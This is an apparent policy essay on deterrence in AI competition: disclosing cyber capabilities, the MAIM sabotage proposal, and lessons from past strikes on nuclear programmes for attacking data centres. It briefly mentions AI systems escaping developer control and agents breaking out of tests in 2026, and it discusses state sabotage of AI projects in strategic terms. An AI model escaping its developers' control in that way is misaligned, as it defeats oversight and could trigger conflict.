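Whether it is better to reveal a capability or hide it can change over time. In the 1960s the United States secretly tracked Soviet missile submarines, until an American spy ring revealed this to Moscow. The Soviet navy responded by building longer-range missiles so its submarines could stay near home. By the 1980s the Americans had recovered much of their ability to track the submarines, and they talked about it publicly. Austin Long told International Security that the Americans had become confident the Soviets could not easily build quieter submarines. One former official said the Americans wanted to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. Long thinks this was fairly effective, although nobody can say what the Soviets would have built otherwise.

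A state can also reveal what a capability does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that it had stealth aircraft, and reportedly fed them misleading technical information. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter these aircraft. Holmes recommends showing that a force can hit ships at long range while hiding the data on its missiles and sensors. He adds that a weapon kept completely secret may work badly, because its users cannot practise with it in realistic conditions.

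*Getting More Deterrence Out of Deliberate Capability Revelation* (Lewis, 1989) gives three reasons to expect little from revealing a capability during a crisis, even though the apparent closeness of war makes it look attractive. Technical experts may be impressed, but the message can weaken before it reaches political leaders. Governments usually get into crises for political reasons, which new information about weapons does not remove. And even if the rival backs down, it can adapt and return later. Lewis sees a modest role for occasional revelations in peacetime, because a rival whose estimates have been wrong several times may trust them less and become more cautious.

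Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, also see more value in revealing capabilities in peacetime. They find that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and the rival may struggle to counter it. Most of their evidence comes from American choices in the Cold War, so it is less informative about a competition in which companies reveal new systems every few weeks.

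### A worked example

Suppose that war would do 100 units of damage to a state and has a 20 percent chance of happening. The state has a secret capability that would cut the damage to 50 units. Revealing the capability would lower the chance of war to 12 percent, but the rival might then find a way to counter it.

| Choice | Chance of war | Cost of war | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the capability secret | 20% | 50 | 10 |
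| Reveal it, and the rival fully counters it | 12% | 100 | 12 |
| Reveal it, and half its value survives | 12% | 75 | 9 |

The state should reveal the capability if more than a third of its value would survive disclosure. If exactly a third survived, war would mean a loss of about 83, and a 12 percent chance of war would mean an expected loss of about 10, the same as keeping the secret. If none survived, revealing the capability would be worthwhile only if it brought the chance of war below 10 percent.

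The result also depends on how long the deterrent effect lasts. If the rival fully counters the capability and then becomes as willing to fight as before, the expected loss rises to 20. This is the main reason to be cautious about revealing a capability in a crisis. A state can still gain if it uses the pause to get something permanent, such as a settled border.

Cyber capabilities are especially easy to lose. A software flaw may be useful for years while it stays secret, but once its owner demonstrates it, the rival may need only to change a few lines of code and distribute the update. The capability would then be worth almost nothing, so a state would rarely want to reveal a flaw that it has no substitute for, though a state with many such flaws can give one up.

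AI changes this calculation because a model that can find flaws can look for more after a rival repairs all the ones it has found. A developer can therefore reveal the model's success rate without giving away the attacks it would use. The advantage shrinks if the rival first uses AI to find and repair flaws in its own software.

### What developers and testers revealed in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and publicly described its unusually strong ability to find and exploit software flaws, but gave access only to selected organisations. The company said it wanted defenders to repair important software before attackers had tools of similar strength.

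The release was an odd show of strength, since no government, including the American one, can exploit a flaw once it has been repaired. If the release deterred anyone, it did so through denial, because better-protected software gives an attacker less to gain. Restricting access also hid some of the evidence a rival could have used to judge the model for itself.

AISI publishes results from simulated network attacks, such as the July comparison of Kimi K3 with the strongest American models. These results are the closest public equivalent to showing an effect while hiding the mechanism, because readers cannot learn from the scores how to carry out the attacks. They are also more credible than a company's claims about its own product, although a Chinese official might not regard a British and American assessment as neutral.

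A rival's armed forces could reasonably doubt that results from an undefended test network would carry over to their own networks. The scores also illustrate the problem with audiences that Lewis describes. A network specialist can see why getting most of the way through a simulated attack matters, but a political leader probably needs an adviser to explain it, and the adviser may give a self-serving explanation.

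On 1 September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for cybersecurity, the higher of the two levels in its rules on dangerous capabilities. In "Path to Astra" (September 2026), OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach that level. Axios's "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools" (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.

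A rival learns less from the rating than from AISI's scores, because the rating reduces many tests to one word chosen by the developer. But OpenAI also restricted a product it wanted to sell, and by Schelling's reasoning an act that requires a sacrifice is better evidence than a statement. A rival might still suspect that OpenAI was advertising, since a reputation for dangerously capable models can also attract customers and investors.

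Anthropic, AISI and OpenAI presented these disclosures as safety measures. None of them named a foreign act it wanted to prevent or a penalty for committing it, and none commands armed forces that could impose one. Lonergan observes that private firms may not share the aims of the governments that rely on them. Washington may have gained some deterrence from the companies' announcements, but it did not control what they revealed or when.

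The disclosures are not publicly known to have led China to stop or slow any AI project. The clearest official response to the wider situation was diplomatic. In late September, after a summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, as Axios reported in "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (September 2026). Neither government accepted a limit on development. The disclosures may have contributed to the agreement, but so may incidents that summer in which AI agents broke into real organisations during tests.

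Chinese leaders know how to use displays of strength. War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* describes how China moved from hiding its strength to showing off new missiles, as at a military parade in 2015. There is no clear sign that Chinese leaders took the American cyber results as a similar message, but a government that had privately become more cautious would have little reason to say so.

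### Whether showing a capability spurs imitation

A demonstration can make a rival try harder to build the same thing. Fear gives the rival a motive, and proof that the capability works removes the risk of spending money on something impossible, which worried Franck and colleagues. The technology can also spread to other states, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Correspondence*, a debate over Green and Long's argument.

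Imitation can reverse the result of the worked example. Suppose that half the capability's value survives, but the rival builds its own copy, which adds 30 to the cost of a war. The expected loss from revealing is then 12 percent of 105, or 12.6, which is more than the 10 from secrecy. But if the rival would have built the copy anyway, the expected loss from secrecy rises to 20 percent of 80, or 16, and revealing is better again. So imitation is a reason for secrecy only to the extent that the demonstration causes it or speeds it up.

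The 2026 evidence does not show that Anthropic's April announcement prompted imitation. AISI reported in July that the lag in cyber tasks was narrowing, but one of the models behind that finding, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was already available by 1 May, so its developers had only weeks to respond. Epoch AI measures the lag differently, but its October estimate for the newer GLM-5.3 gives no sign of a sudden acceleration after April.

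Chinese firms kept releasing capable models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 three months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and it has published the weights, so it did not copy Anthropic's restrictions. This is evidence that the American disclosures did not deter Chinese developers, but it is weak evidence of imitation, because Moonshot was already building frontier models.

Chinese laboratories had many other reasons to improve at cyber tasks. The skills overlap with ordinary programming, which customers pay for, and American companies had been publishing their models' scores for years. Any government programme responding to the disclosures would probably be secret and might take more than a few months to produce results.

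How a developer reveals a capability affects how easily others can copy it. Distillation requires a model's outputs, so publishing a score while restricting access gives imitators a target but little training data, whereas a general release gives them both. Anthropic therefore did more to prevent copying by restricting access to Mythos Preview than it would have by releasing the model generally and withholding its scores.

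## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government can show a rival a powerful AI system without making clear which acts would bring a response. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would respond to a rival's bid for sole dominance in AI with sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which also describes subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

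### The case for MAIM

The argument has five steps:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could probably dominate all its rivals, even those with nuclear weapons.
2. Its rivals could not trust it to leave them alone, and they would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
3. States can already spy on and disrupt the largest AI projects.
4. They would rather sabotage a rival's project than accept either danger.
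5. Because every state knows this, none will try to get superintelligence first.

The claim that a lead in AI would bring dominance depends mostly on intelligence recursion, so any reason to doubt that a lead would be decisive is also a reason to doubt MAIM.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states can already disrupt AI projects. Leading models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that a developer cannot easily put them underground. Most laboratories have weak security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a developer needs to stay competitive.

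Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default, meaning that states are already in this situation, and in its simplest form it needs no treaty. They also recommend that states strengthen it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that Hendrycks and colleagues blur the prediction and the recommendation, and a defender of MAIM who replied below the article conceded that the MAIM paper could have been clearer. The prediction and the recommendation need different evidence, because states might sabotage each other's projects even if it made everyone less safe.

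A state would begin with mild measures and escalate if its rival carried on, moving from espionage through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres to broader hostilities, which would threaten targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the state find out whether harsher ones are needed. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney would also count stealing model weights as maiming, because it narrows the gap between the two sides.

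Hendrycks and colleagues recommend several measures to keep the ladder from leading to war:

- States should tell each other which projects they would sabotage and how their responses would escalate.
- They should not protect AI facilities so heavily that rivals could stop a project only by drastic means.
- They should build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.
- They should learn to tell a destabilising project from a data centre that serves ordinary customers.
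- They should let each other check compliance, through spying at first and later through inspections, perhaps with the help of AI.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

The name MAIM suggests a comparison with mutual assured destruction (MAD). Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work and check whether MAIM has each one.

| Why MAD works | The situation in MAIM |
|---|---|
| Nobody could mistake a nuclear attack for anything else | AI advances in small steps, and it is unclear which one is too many |
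| A state can see the missiles coming | A rival could hide a project or misjudge what it can do |
| The victim knows who attacked | Investigators may struggle to identify a saboteur |
| Retaliatory forces survive a first strike | A state may be unable to respond to a rival with advanced AI |
| Retaliation would almost certainly cause devastation | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild |
| Nuclear weapons stay inert until someone launches them | An AI system may escape its developer's control |
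| Both sides understand all this | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Mazarr's more basic criticism is that "MAIM inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD". He thinks nuclear peace came from guaranteed retaliation, whereas MAIM depends on the ability to move first. The threat also ends if the targeted project succeeds, because the winner could then stop its rivals from attacking.

The ABM Treaty left cities open to attack, but both superpowers kept their missiles as safe as they could, which made it easier for each to wait in a crisis. MAIM, by contrast, works only if the AI project that rivals fear stays vulnerable.

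Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They write that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation" and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think it is unhelpful to test MAIM against MAD's assumptions, since MAD has lasted even though events have strained those assumptions. They also ask less of MAIM than strategists asked of MAD, since it only has to delay dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify.

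That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM is a poor copy of MAD. But without retaliation, it is less clear that MAIM is deterrence at all. Hendrycks and Khoja call it preemption, which to strategists usually means striking an enemy who is about to attack. Sabotaging a research project because of what its owner might do with the result fits the usual definition of a preventive attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja would reply that a state can consider a bid for total dominance an act of war. They say the RAND researchers who called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" mistook self-defence for aggression. Their reply works if everyone knows the project is a bid for dominance. But a developer can use the same chips, staff and methods to build a better commercial model, and its own government may not know how far it intends to go.

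A threat of sabotage can still be deterrence by denial. A developer has less reason to start a project it expects to fail, whether the failure would come before or after an attack. But the rival must know which project to avoid, and the saboteur must leave the rival alone if it does. If either condition is missing, MAIM is a standing plan for preventive force that may frighten some rivals as a side effect. In late 2026 it was closer to such a plan, because neither Washington nor Beijing was publicly known to have told the other which AI project it would sabotage.

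### When losing the project is punishment enough

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a state gains very little by giving in to even a clear and credible threat of sabotage, because it loses its project just as it would if it defied the threat and was sabotaged.

Suppose a state's project costs 20 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded, and sabotage would destroy it with probability s. The state's expected gain from going ahead is 100 × (1 − s) − 20, so the threat deters only if sabotage would succeed more than 80 percent of the time. If the saboteur also inflicts a penalty of 50 when it destroys the project, the expected gain is 100 × (1 − s) − 50s − 20, and the threshold falls to about 53 percent. For a project worth V that costs C, with a penalty P, the threat deters when s is greater than (V − C) / (V + P).

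The result changes a great deal with the state's alternatives and with the size of the prize.

| Situation | Sabotage must succeed more than |
|---|---|
| Project worth 100, cost 20, no penalty | 80% of the time |
| The same, with a penalty of 50 | 53% |
| Project worth 1,000, cost 20, no penalty | 98% |
| Project worth 100, and the state loses another 40 unless it succeeds, because its rival gets there first | 86% |
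| Project worth 100, but the state could build a safer one worth 70 for the same cost, which nobody would sabotage | 30% |

MIRI, a US institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the belief that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance makes sabotage seem necessary, but also makes a state willing to take enormous risks to build it. MIRI adds that sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers can restart from the last sound version of a model. If the delayed project is still worth 60, the state gains 40 by going ahead even when sabotage is certain.

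A penalty would strengthen deterrence, but to impose one the saboteur would have to attack something besides the project. Such an attack is at the top of the escalation ladder, and threatening it is a threat of punishment rather than denial. MIRI notes that punishment tends to be less stable than denial and more likely to lead to further escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a rival from pursuing superintelligence. A state can threaten to sabotage only the most dangerous methods, above all intelligence recursion, which would give the rival a reason to choose a slower, safer route. The rival would also have to spend money on defences. If those cost 30, the project costs 50 in all, and sabotage needs to succeed only half the time to deter the rival, although the defences would make it less likely to succeed.

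The last row of the table supports their answer. A rival that can keep most of the benefit by avoiding one method is much easier to deter than a rival that must give up everything. But if the safer project were worth only 40, sabotage would again have to succeed more than 60 percent of the time. The rival must also believe that nobody will sabotage the safer project. MAIM's strength therefore depends largely on whether developers can separate intelligence recursion from other AI research, and whether outsiders can tell them apart.

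### Whether a state could see what its rival was doing

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that outsiders could tell the difference. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he argues that spies would look mainly for chips, computing power and data centres, although new algorithms and better use of data can matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, cost much less to develop than its American competitors, and officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

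Arnold describes two mistakes the United States could make. It might conclude that China was stockpiling chips to race to superintelligence, when the chips were for a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new kind of model until China had already won. False alarms could be common even if the intelligence were good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suspicious projects are real bids for dominance, and a spy agency flags 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the harmless projects. It would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects, so 68 percent of its alarms would be false.

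Better spying would also cause problems, because an agent who can measure a rival's progress can probably steal the rival's methods too. Each side would want to hide its progress to avoid sabotage, and might spread false information to look weaker than it was. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China, since security at American laboratories is lax and Chinese companies have strong ties to a state that watches its people closely. Chinese developers often publish their models, which helps the Americans somewhat.

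Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would lead frightened governments to misread each other even without MAIM. They think deterrence is a realistic way to get inspections started, since governments will be slow to allow them without a strong motive.

MIRI finds it circular to use the threat of sabotage to make a rival accept inspections, because without inspections the threatening state cannot tell when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the AI project until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be compellence, and the rival would have every reason to resist it as blackmail.

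Even without inspections, espionage could reveal something about a rival's AI work. A very large data centre is hard to hide, and a state could notice unusual activity among a laboratory's scientists. But METR could estimate the speedup at Anthropic only roughly, even with the company's help, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right that governments would spy and worry without MAIM, but a policy of acting on those worries makes each mistake more damaging.

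### Where to draw the line

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a state should respond when a rival has a large fleet of AI systems doing AI research without people. MIRI objects that this would be too late. A model that writes software well for ordinary customers may also be good at AI research, so permitted work is already close to an intelligence recursion. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a given task, and they can make a finished model considerably more capable by giving it better tools or further training.

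A developer can also approach a red line in steps too small to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing. By Anthropic's own index, Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. A foreign government that wanted to intervene before full automation would have to choose a higher threshold, such as 40 or 70 percent, and trust the company to report the share accurately.

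Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the objection about speed to David Abecassis. They answer that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line at "AGI" would be too vague, but think that governments can start with an ambiguous line and clarify it by talking.

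Oscar Delaney gives a similar example in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. Nobody has said exactly what a Russian jet or drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so.

These examples show that a vague threat can deter, but attacking a power grid and entering foreign airspace are easy to recognise. A rival also knows how to stay well clear of these acts. An AI developer cannot do the same, because improving its models is its ordinary business and every improvement brings it closer to the point that might provoke sabotage. The intact power grid is also weak evidence of deterrence, since it may mean only that no rival wanted to attack it.

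MIRI would move the line much further back, to the production of advanced chips or the number of chips in one place. Satellites and inspectors can check these far more easily than they can judge a model's abilities. A line at recursion is hard to monitor but would leave most AI research alone, whereas a limit on chips would also hold back medicine, commerce and everything else that uses them, so governments would be less willing to accept it.

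### Whether a state would carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that a rival could deter the sabotage itself. They point out that the United States said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who considered attacking an American AI project would have to weigh that risk, and a missile strike on a data centre would be even more dangerous. They might accept the risk of American dominance later rather than risk an immediate nuclear war.

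Hendrycks and Khoja use almost the same fact to show that vague threats work. If they are right, Wildeford and Delaney's objection becomes stronger, because a threat that protects the American power grid may also protect the data centres that depend on it. A state could try to avoid a nuclear response by limiting its sabotage, but limited sabotage is also the least likely to stop a determined rival.

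The two sides also disagree about how much a saboteur would have to hit. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja are thinking of a few very large facilities, which a state could disable much more easily. Both may be right, since a state might be able to interrupt one enormous training run but not stop a country's AI research. The saboteur would gain little, however, if the country moved the work elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney expect training runs to become harder to interrupt as developers learn to train models across several sites.

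Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection about attribution by arguing that the risk of sabotage can deter a project whether or not the victim finds out who was responsible. This is true of deterrence by denial, because a developer that expects failure need not know its cause. But they also want early acts of sabotage to signal to a rival that it has crossed a line, which anonymous acts cannot do. A developer might mistake covert sabotage for a software fault, or blame a criminal or the wrong country. Even if it guessed correctly, it would not know how to make the sabotage stop. A saboteur that wants its rival to change course eventually has to admit what it did, which exposes it to retaliation.

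AI makes attackers harder to identify. Wildeford and Delaney warned that an advanced system could imitate another country's hackers, and that an autonomous swarm might attack with no clear operator. In the summer of 2026, some agents from an American laboratory broke out of a test. If that happened again and the agents damaged a Chinese data centre, Chinese officials could easily mistake the damage for the start of a sabotage campaign.

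Delaney has put numbers on the whole argument, assuming that the United States leads:

- He gives a probability of about 70 percent that China would expect a US monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If so, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months.
- If China did, he thinks there is about a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

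Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent. On these figures, the chance of attacks that cause a long delay is 42 percent, whether or not the United States then backs down. Backing down after an attack would be compellence. Deterrence in the strict sense would require the United States to hold back before China attacked, which Delaney notes it might do if it expected to lose the confrontation. His numbers are personal judgements and the three steps affect one another, but his estimate shows that someone can take MAIM seriously and still think it less likely than not.

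### The pressure to strike early

In their commentary, Rehman and colleagues warn that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each government would study the other's research for signs of a breakthrough, know that the other was doing the same, and fear acting too late. Arnold describes how these fears could reinforce each other. A state close to superintelligence expects an attack, so it considers attacking first, and its rival can reason the same way.

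The pressure to act depends on whether the opportunity is disappearing. Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival's project is dangerous. The state would lose 100 if a dangerous project succeeded, and 10 by carrying out sabotage. Sabotage would work 70 percent of the time today. In six months the state will know whether the project is dangerous, but by then the rival may have better defences.

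If the state acts now, it loses 10 and still faces a 9 percent chance of losing 100, because sabotage fails 30 percent of the time and the project is dangerous 30 percent of the time. Its expected loss is 19. If it waits and sabotage is just as likely to work later, its expected loss is 0.3 × (10 + 30) = 12, so it should wait. If the rival's defences will cut the success rate to 30 percent, the expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × (10 + 70) = 24, so the state should act now. It should do so whenever the later success rate will be below about 47 percent, even though it thinks the project is probably harmless.

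The best argument for the advice not to protect AI facilities too heavily is that a rival has time to make sure before sabotaging a vulnerable project, but does not have that time if the project is about to move into a bunker. The advice is hard to follow, though, because the same protection keeps out thieves. A company that kept its laboratory easy to enter for the sake of stability would also make theft easier for criminals and smaller states that have no part in the arrangement.

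Hendrycks and Khoja think that without cooperation, rational states would escalate in any case, and that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' best models. A ladder of mild measures might be preferable to that. Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each makes its own society more resilient. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience.

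If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive gradually, a government loses little by waiting and has no good reason to be quick to sabotage a rival. A government that believed him could still feel pressure to act quickly if it thought its rival did not.

### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

MAIM needs two governments that can say what they fear, what they would do about it and how they would check. The main public step towards this is the incident channel and dialogue that the United States and China announced after the September summit in Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and the Chinese State Council, which both said the dialogue would cover "risks and benefits" and that the next exchange would take place in or by November.

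The White House text uses the term "super intelligence" and the State Council text uses "AI". The terms are closer in meaning than they look, because Trump had started using "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. But this usage makes it harder to state a threat like MAIM's clearly. An American official who warned China against "building superintelligence" might now mean a system far beyond human ability, or any strong model.

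By November, the US and Chinese governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He also expected them to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, but said that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI. These remarks appear in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports the same aims.

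The incident channel could help with attribution. If an American AI system escaped and damaged a Chinese network, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. But Beijing might not believe it, because a government that had sabotaged a rival would have good reason to give the same excuse. Comparing tests could in time give the two sides a shared way to describe dangerous abilities, which they would need before they could agree on a red line.

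These announcements do not address sabotage. In them, neither government says which projects it would not tolerate or offers to let the other inspect a data centre. A channel for reporting accidents also works differently from a channel for threats, because officials will be slower to admit an accident if the other side might treat it as evidence of a forbidden project.

Later that month Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). No written statement from the talks includes this agreement. A spoken promise can still matter, but other officials cannot cite it in a dispute. This promise also covers the use of AI in war, not the research that MAIM is about.

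At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposed anything "to control or stifle" superintelligence. This American position is a problem for MAIM, because a threat to sabotage Chinese projects would be a more credible deterrent if Washington could promise that its own companies would observe the same limit. Without that promise, Beijing would have to choose between losing its project to sabotage and giving it up while the Americans continued theirs.

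## Attacking a rival's AI programme, and surviving an attack

No state is publicly known to have attacked another state's AI programme to hold it back. The evidence on what such an attack would achieve comes mostly from attacks on nuclear programmes. States have bombed these programmes' facilities, infected their computers with malicious software and assassinated their scientists. Some of these attacks delayed the programmes, but experts still disagree about how long the delays were.

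### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A pre-emptive attack hits an enemy that seems about to attack, while a preventive attack hits one that may become dangerous later. In June 1967 Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force while Egyptian troops were massing near its border. Most writers call that attack pre-emptive, though some historians doubt that Egypt was about to invade. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because the reactor had not yet started up.

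A pre-emptive attacker can cite evidence such as troops and aircraft, but a preventive attacker has only a forecast. Many international lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but few accept it against a danger that is years away. The United Nations Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak raid. Bombing a data centre because of what a future AI system might do would also be preventive.

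A preventive attack is brute force in Schelling's sense, although governments sometimes describe it as a message, because it works even if the target learns nothing from it. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help, and did not admit it until 2018. Israel's silence made it easier for Syria's president not to retaliate, but the attack's success did not depend on his response.

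An attacker can follow its attack with a threat. After the Osirak raid, Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, announced that Israel would not let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. He meant to deter other states, but Syria later built its reactor anyway.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

| Case | What happened | Estimated delay | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States studied an attack and decided against it | None | Certain, but nobody knows what an attack would have done |
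| Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor | From none to about ten years | Low, and historians disagree |
| Syria, 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroyed an unfinished reactor | Permanent so far | Fairly high, though civil war began in 2011 |
| Iran, about 2009–10 | The Stuxnet worm wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges | From none to two years | Low |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites | From a few months to two years or more | Low, because inspectors lost access |

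The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the Chinese case from declassified papers. In 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the next year concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which would probably only delay the programme. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, and China tested its bomb a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, so a strike planned around plutonium would have missed the uranium.

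The dispute over Osirak is about what Iraq would have done without the raid. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who drew on Iraqi sources, argues that Iraq's weapons effort had little direction before 1981 and that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a serious secret programme. By one widely cited account, the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. Defenders of the raid answer that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. Both can be right, since the raid may have made Iraq want a bomb more while making it harder to build one. After the 1991 war, inspectors found a large enrichment effort that foreign intelligence services had mostly missed.

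Estimates of the delay caused by Stuxnet also vary widely. American officials told the press that it had set Iran's nuclear programme back by up to two years. But the researcher Ivanka Barzashka found that Iran's production of enriched uranium kept rising, and argued that the worm may have helped the programme by exposing weaknesses that Iran then repaired.

After the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". A leaked initial American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months, and the Pentagon later said one to two years. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The conflict also continued, and eight months later the United States and Israel attacked Iran's military and senior leaders (Vogt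 and Kollars, *Data Center Warfare*, 2026).

Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or considered doing so. Attacks were more likely if the two states had fought before, if the state building the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policies diverged. They found that governments would accept very serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), they concluded that some attacks had delayed nuclear programmes, but only under narrow conditions. Such attacks are rare, so one or two cases can change the statistical results considerably.

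The clearest success was in Syria, where the target was a single building that the country could not easily replace without foreign help. Iran had its own engineers and workshops and could rebuild. China's AI programme looks more like Iran's nuclear programme, because its researchers and algorithms would survive an attack on any one site. But advanced chips are scarce in China, and a strike would do more lasting damage if the owner could not buy replacements.

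### Data centres as targets

Iran responded to the February 2026 attack with missiles and drones, and in March it hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The strikes caused cloud outages in the region, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to its data centres elsewhere. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports that the strikes also knocked some American warfighting capabilities offline, but gives no details.

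Iran's strikes showed that a state will hit commercial data centres and can damage them without very advanced weapons. Vogt and Kollars expect the largest new data centre campuses to become high-value targets in future wars. But Iran was already at war and was not trying to stop anyone from building a stronger AI system, so its strikes are poor evidence that a government would start a war by bombing a data centre.

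The June 2025 strikes on Iran help test Mazarr's claim that neither Washington nor Beijing could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The United States used more than 125 aircraft against three sites, after Israel had spent days destroying Iran's air defences. But those sites included a plant inside a mountain, while a data centre's transformers and cooling equipment often stand in the open. Firing four cruise missiles at each of 300 data centres would take 1,200 missiles, and the United States has bought several thousand Tomahawks.

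The number of weapons probably doesn't rule out a conventional American attack on China. The harder problem is that American ships and aircraft would have to fire from near China's coast, past dense air defences, while Chinese forces fired back. That would start a major war, which supports Mazarr's broader point that the threat is hard to believe. His point applies more strongly to a Chinese threat against the United States, because China has few non-nuclear weapons that can reach the American mainland. Either country could still use hackers or saboteurs against a few important sites.

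The timing of an attack would also matter. Bombing a data centre during training destroys chips that the project needs, but a finished model may survive the bombing if a copy is kept elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a single drive. Destroying the data centre would then limit how many copies of the model the rival could run, but the rival would still have the model.

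### *Superpowers and AGI* and the replies to it

The best-known public discussion of striking Chinese data centres is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Stokes assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether or when it will arrive, and asks how the United States and China would behave before either has it, once one does, and once both do.

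Stokes's summary lists nine recommendations, none of which is bombing. The closest is an exercise in which officials would work out under what circumstances, and how, Washington might act against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes also recommends preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first, AI-focused diplomatic channels with China, and better ways to track progress towards AGI.

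The body of the paper goes further than the summary. Stokes considers what a state that had fallen behind could do. One option is sabotage by infiltrators or hackers, which he says "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). According to TechRadar, he calls missiles and bombs the "final option" and the one with the greatest risk of escalation. He also discusses striking before China has AGI. Agencies would have to work out which facilities to attack, with which weapons, and how likely a general war would be.

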